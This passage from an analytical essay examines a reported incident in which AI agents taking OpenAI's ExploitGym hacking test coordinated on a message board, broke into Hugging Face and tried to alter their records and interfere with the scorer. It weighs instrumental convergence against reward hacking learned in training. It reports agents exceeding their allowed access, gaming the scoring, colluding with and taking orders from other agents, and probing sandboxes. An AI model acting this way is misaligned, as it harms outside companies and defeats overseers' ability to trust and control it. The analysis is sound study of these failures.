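According to METR, however, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn there how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal it. But a paper they had read about ExploitGym led them to expect that the scorer would examine their records and reject a flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to make a flag seem honestly earned. They tried to substitute easier programs, alter the records of their actions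 and interfere with the scoring.

METR's account explains the main attack more convincingly. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and a stolen flag would have been no more useful than the one they had calculated. But the two accounts overlap, because records of earlier attempts at the test could have revealed both solutions and details of the scoring. Agents had also searched for test material on Hugging Face before the main attack began.

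METR's evidence has weaknesses. The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse them. They found errors in its work and worried that it described the agents too charitably. OpenAI also required METR to leave out some details, though METR says the report notes any other omission that was important to the conclusions.

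If METR is right about the motive, the agents were breaking into a company to find out what would count as success. This resembles the worry that an agent with an unclear goal might gather resources to clarify it, but these agents had been given a clear goal. OpenAI's instructions told them to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another route, and their long discussions of this rule show that they understood it. They were unsure what the scorer would check. The scorer's checks matter only to an agent that wants to pass whether or not it has done what it was asked to do.

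The agents' uncertainty about the scorer gave them a strong reason to investigate it. Suppose an agent thought the calculated flag had a 10% chance of being accepted. If learning more about the scorer could raise its chance of success to 20%, the agent should accept up to a 50% risk of ruining its chances, because half of 20% is still 10%.

METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. Their false belief about the scorer gave them a reason to keep gathering access for days after they had what they needed. Correcting that belief would have removed the reason for the break-in, but it would also have made cheating easier.

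Bostrom's agent recounts its paperclips because it doubts its own senses, while these agents were unsure whether someone else would accept their work. That uncertainty is much more ordinary, and a useful AI will often have it. A programmer's assistant may not know which tests its code has to pass, and a research agent may not know what a reviewer will demand, but each can usually find out by asking.

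The agents seem to have valued the attack only as a means to an end. One of the board's main organizers hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test, which would let agents swap in easier programs. When it found none, it seemed to lose interest, which an agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had less reason to do. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of computation. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it worked out what it could do.

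### Agents with nothing to lose

Some of the agents weighed risks much as they should under the theory. One had worked out a flag and was more than 90% confident in the evidence for it. It considered a trick that might have helped if the flag failed. It estimated that the trick would matter in less than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of ruining its attempt, so it dropped the idea minutes before submitting.

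We can check this decision with the condition for adding another nine. Suppose the agent had a 95% chance of success without the trick, and the trick would have guaranteed success unless it went wrong. With a 20% risk of ruin, using the trick would have lowered that chance to 80%. The agent had a bounded goal and declined a way to become more certain of achieving it because the extra certainty wasn't worth the risk.

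Other agents had seen the calculated flag and expected the scorer to find it in their records and disqualify them. Organizers recruited them for experiments that would probably end those agents' attempts but might teach the others something about the scorer. One recruit hesitated to give up its large remaining budget but eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

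These agents are examples of the single-minded agent that no one can deter, because it already expects to fail. But their sacrifices are hard to explain if each agent wanted only its own flag, since an agent that expects to fail gains nothing by helping the others, even if it also loses nothing. One agent set up a device to report on the scorer after its own run had ended, and described this as altruistic. METR concluded that agents joined the attack partly because they believed the research would be broadly useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

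So these agents probably cared about more than their tasks, and this made the detour more attractive. Thorstad is right that an agent with several goals may limit how far it pursues any one of them. But here the additional concern was for other agents, not for Hugging Face.

Some agents ended their own runs to help others continue, which is also evidence against a simple drive for self-preservation. This is compatible with Bostrom's view that software with many copies need not try to preserve any particular one.

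METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their assigned task. At least one agent refused after judging the activity malicious, so moral understanding can affect what an agent does, but it didn't restrain most of the agents involved.

### Learned habits or a plan?

The agents' behavior fits the theory of instrumental convergence, but it also fits other explanations. One is that they were imitating people. They had learned from human writing, which includes many stories about hackers, and they behaved like people working together. They reacted to finding the board with "OH MY GOD!", assigned owners to projects, and gave one another deadlines and vetoes. One agent consulted its "gut" before deciding whether to sacrifice its attempt.

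Imitation may well explain the style of the attack and some of its methods, but not why the agents became more likely to break rules as their training went on. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that cheating and attempts to exploit the surrounding computer systems had both become more common. The model had learned from human text before that stage, so something in the later training must have encouraged the behaviour.

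OpenAI's explanation is that it had unintentionally rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the page had no option to change it. The agent searched the machine, gained full control of it, changed the time directly and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and also earned a reward.

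Agents had also learned in training to communicate through improvised channels. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official tool, and thinks they extended this habit to situations where the tool wasn't available. In May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Some of the agents in the July attack had trained while an earlier message board existed.

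On this explanation, the agents may have learned in training that probing whatever system they can reach helps when a tool is missing, without reasoning that access would serve a goal. If so, they should probe in situations that resemble training, even when it doesn't help. An agent that reasons from a goal can take steps it has never taken before, and will stop probing when that gets in the way of the goal.

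The July records contain signs of both. The agents repeated methods that had worked in training, but they also compared risks, abandoned unpromising projects and put together a plan that took hundreds of them several days. A learned habit of probing systems could explain how an agent found the message board, but it explains less fully why one calculated that a further trick wasn't worth the risk.

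Rewarded cheating and instrumental convergence aren't really competing explanations either. Changing the time of a post and rebuilding a piece of software are unrelated goals, but full access to the machine helped with both. If training rewards success at many different tasks, and access helps with most of them, training will also reward gaining access. Barnett and Gillen describe this process with their factory manager. The usefulness of power could therefore shape an agent during training, even if the agent never works out that power is useful. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures whether the model had come to value access for its own sake or had only become more willing to use it.

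Messages from other agents may have changed what some agents were trying to do. METR notes that agents received assignments once they reached the board and may have treated these as instructions. Barnett and Gillen had imagined a similar case, in which an AI learns to take its goal from the text in front of it and later mistakes some other text for a new goal. An agent that joined the attack because a more senior-sounding agent told it to may not have been looking for a way to pass its own test. Treating messages as instructions could help explain why nearly every agent on the board took part so quickly.

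The setting was also unusual. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it gave them hacking tasks, large budgets and fewer safeguards than the systems its customers use. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, which ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events.

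In follow-up tests, OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym could become more than a hundred times less likely to break into outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that its products use. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. If this result holds up, it suggests that much of the behaviour depended on cues in the setting, since an agent that wanted only a flag and treated every rule as an obstacle would have tried to get around these instructions too. But the tests were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them on its own models. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven agents behaving this way where 700 had before, and a single agent was enough to start the message board in July.

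Impossible tasks are the most realistic part of this evidence. OpenAI unintentionally set one in May, when it asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents and then blocked its access to them. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to break through to the internet. Outside the laboratory, files will go missing and passwords will expire, which can make an ordinary task impossible even when nobody means to test the agent.
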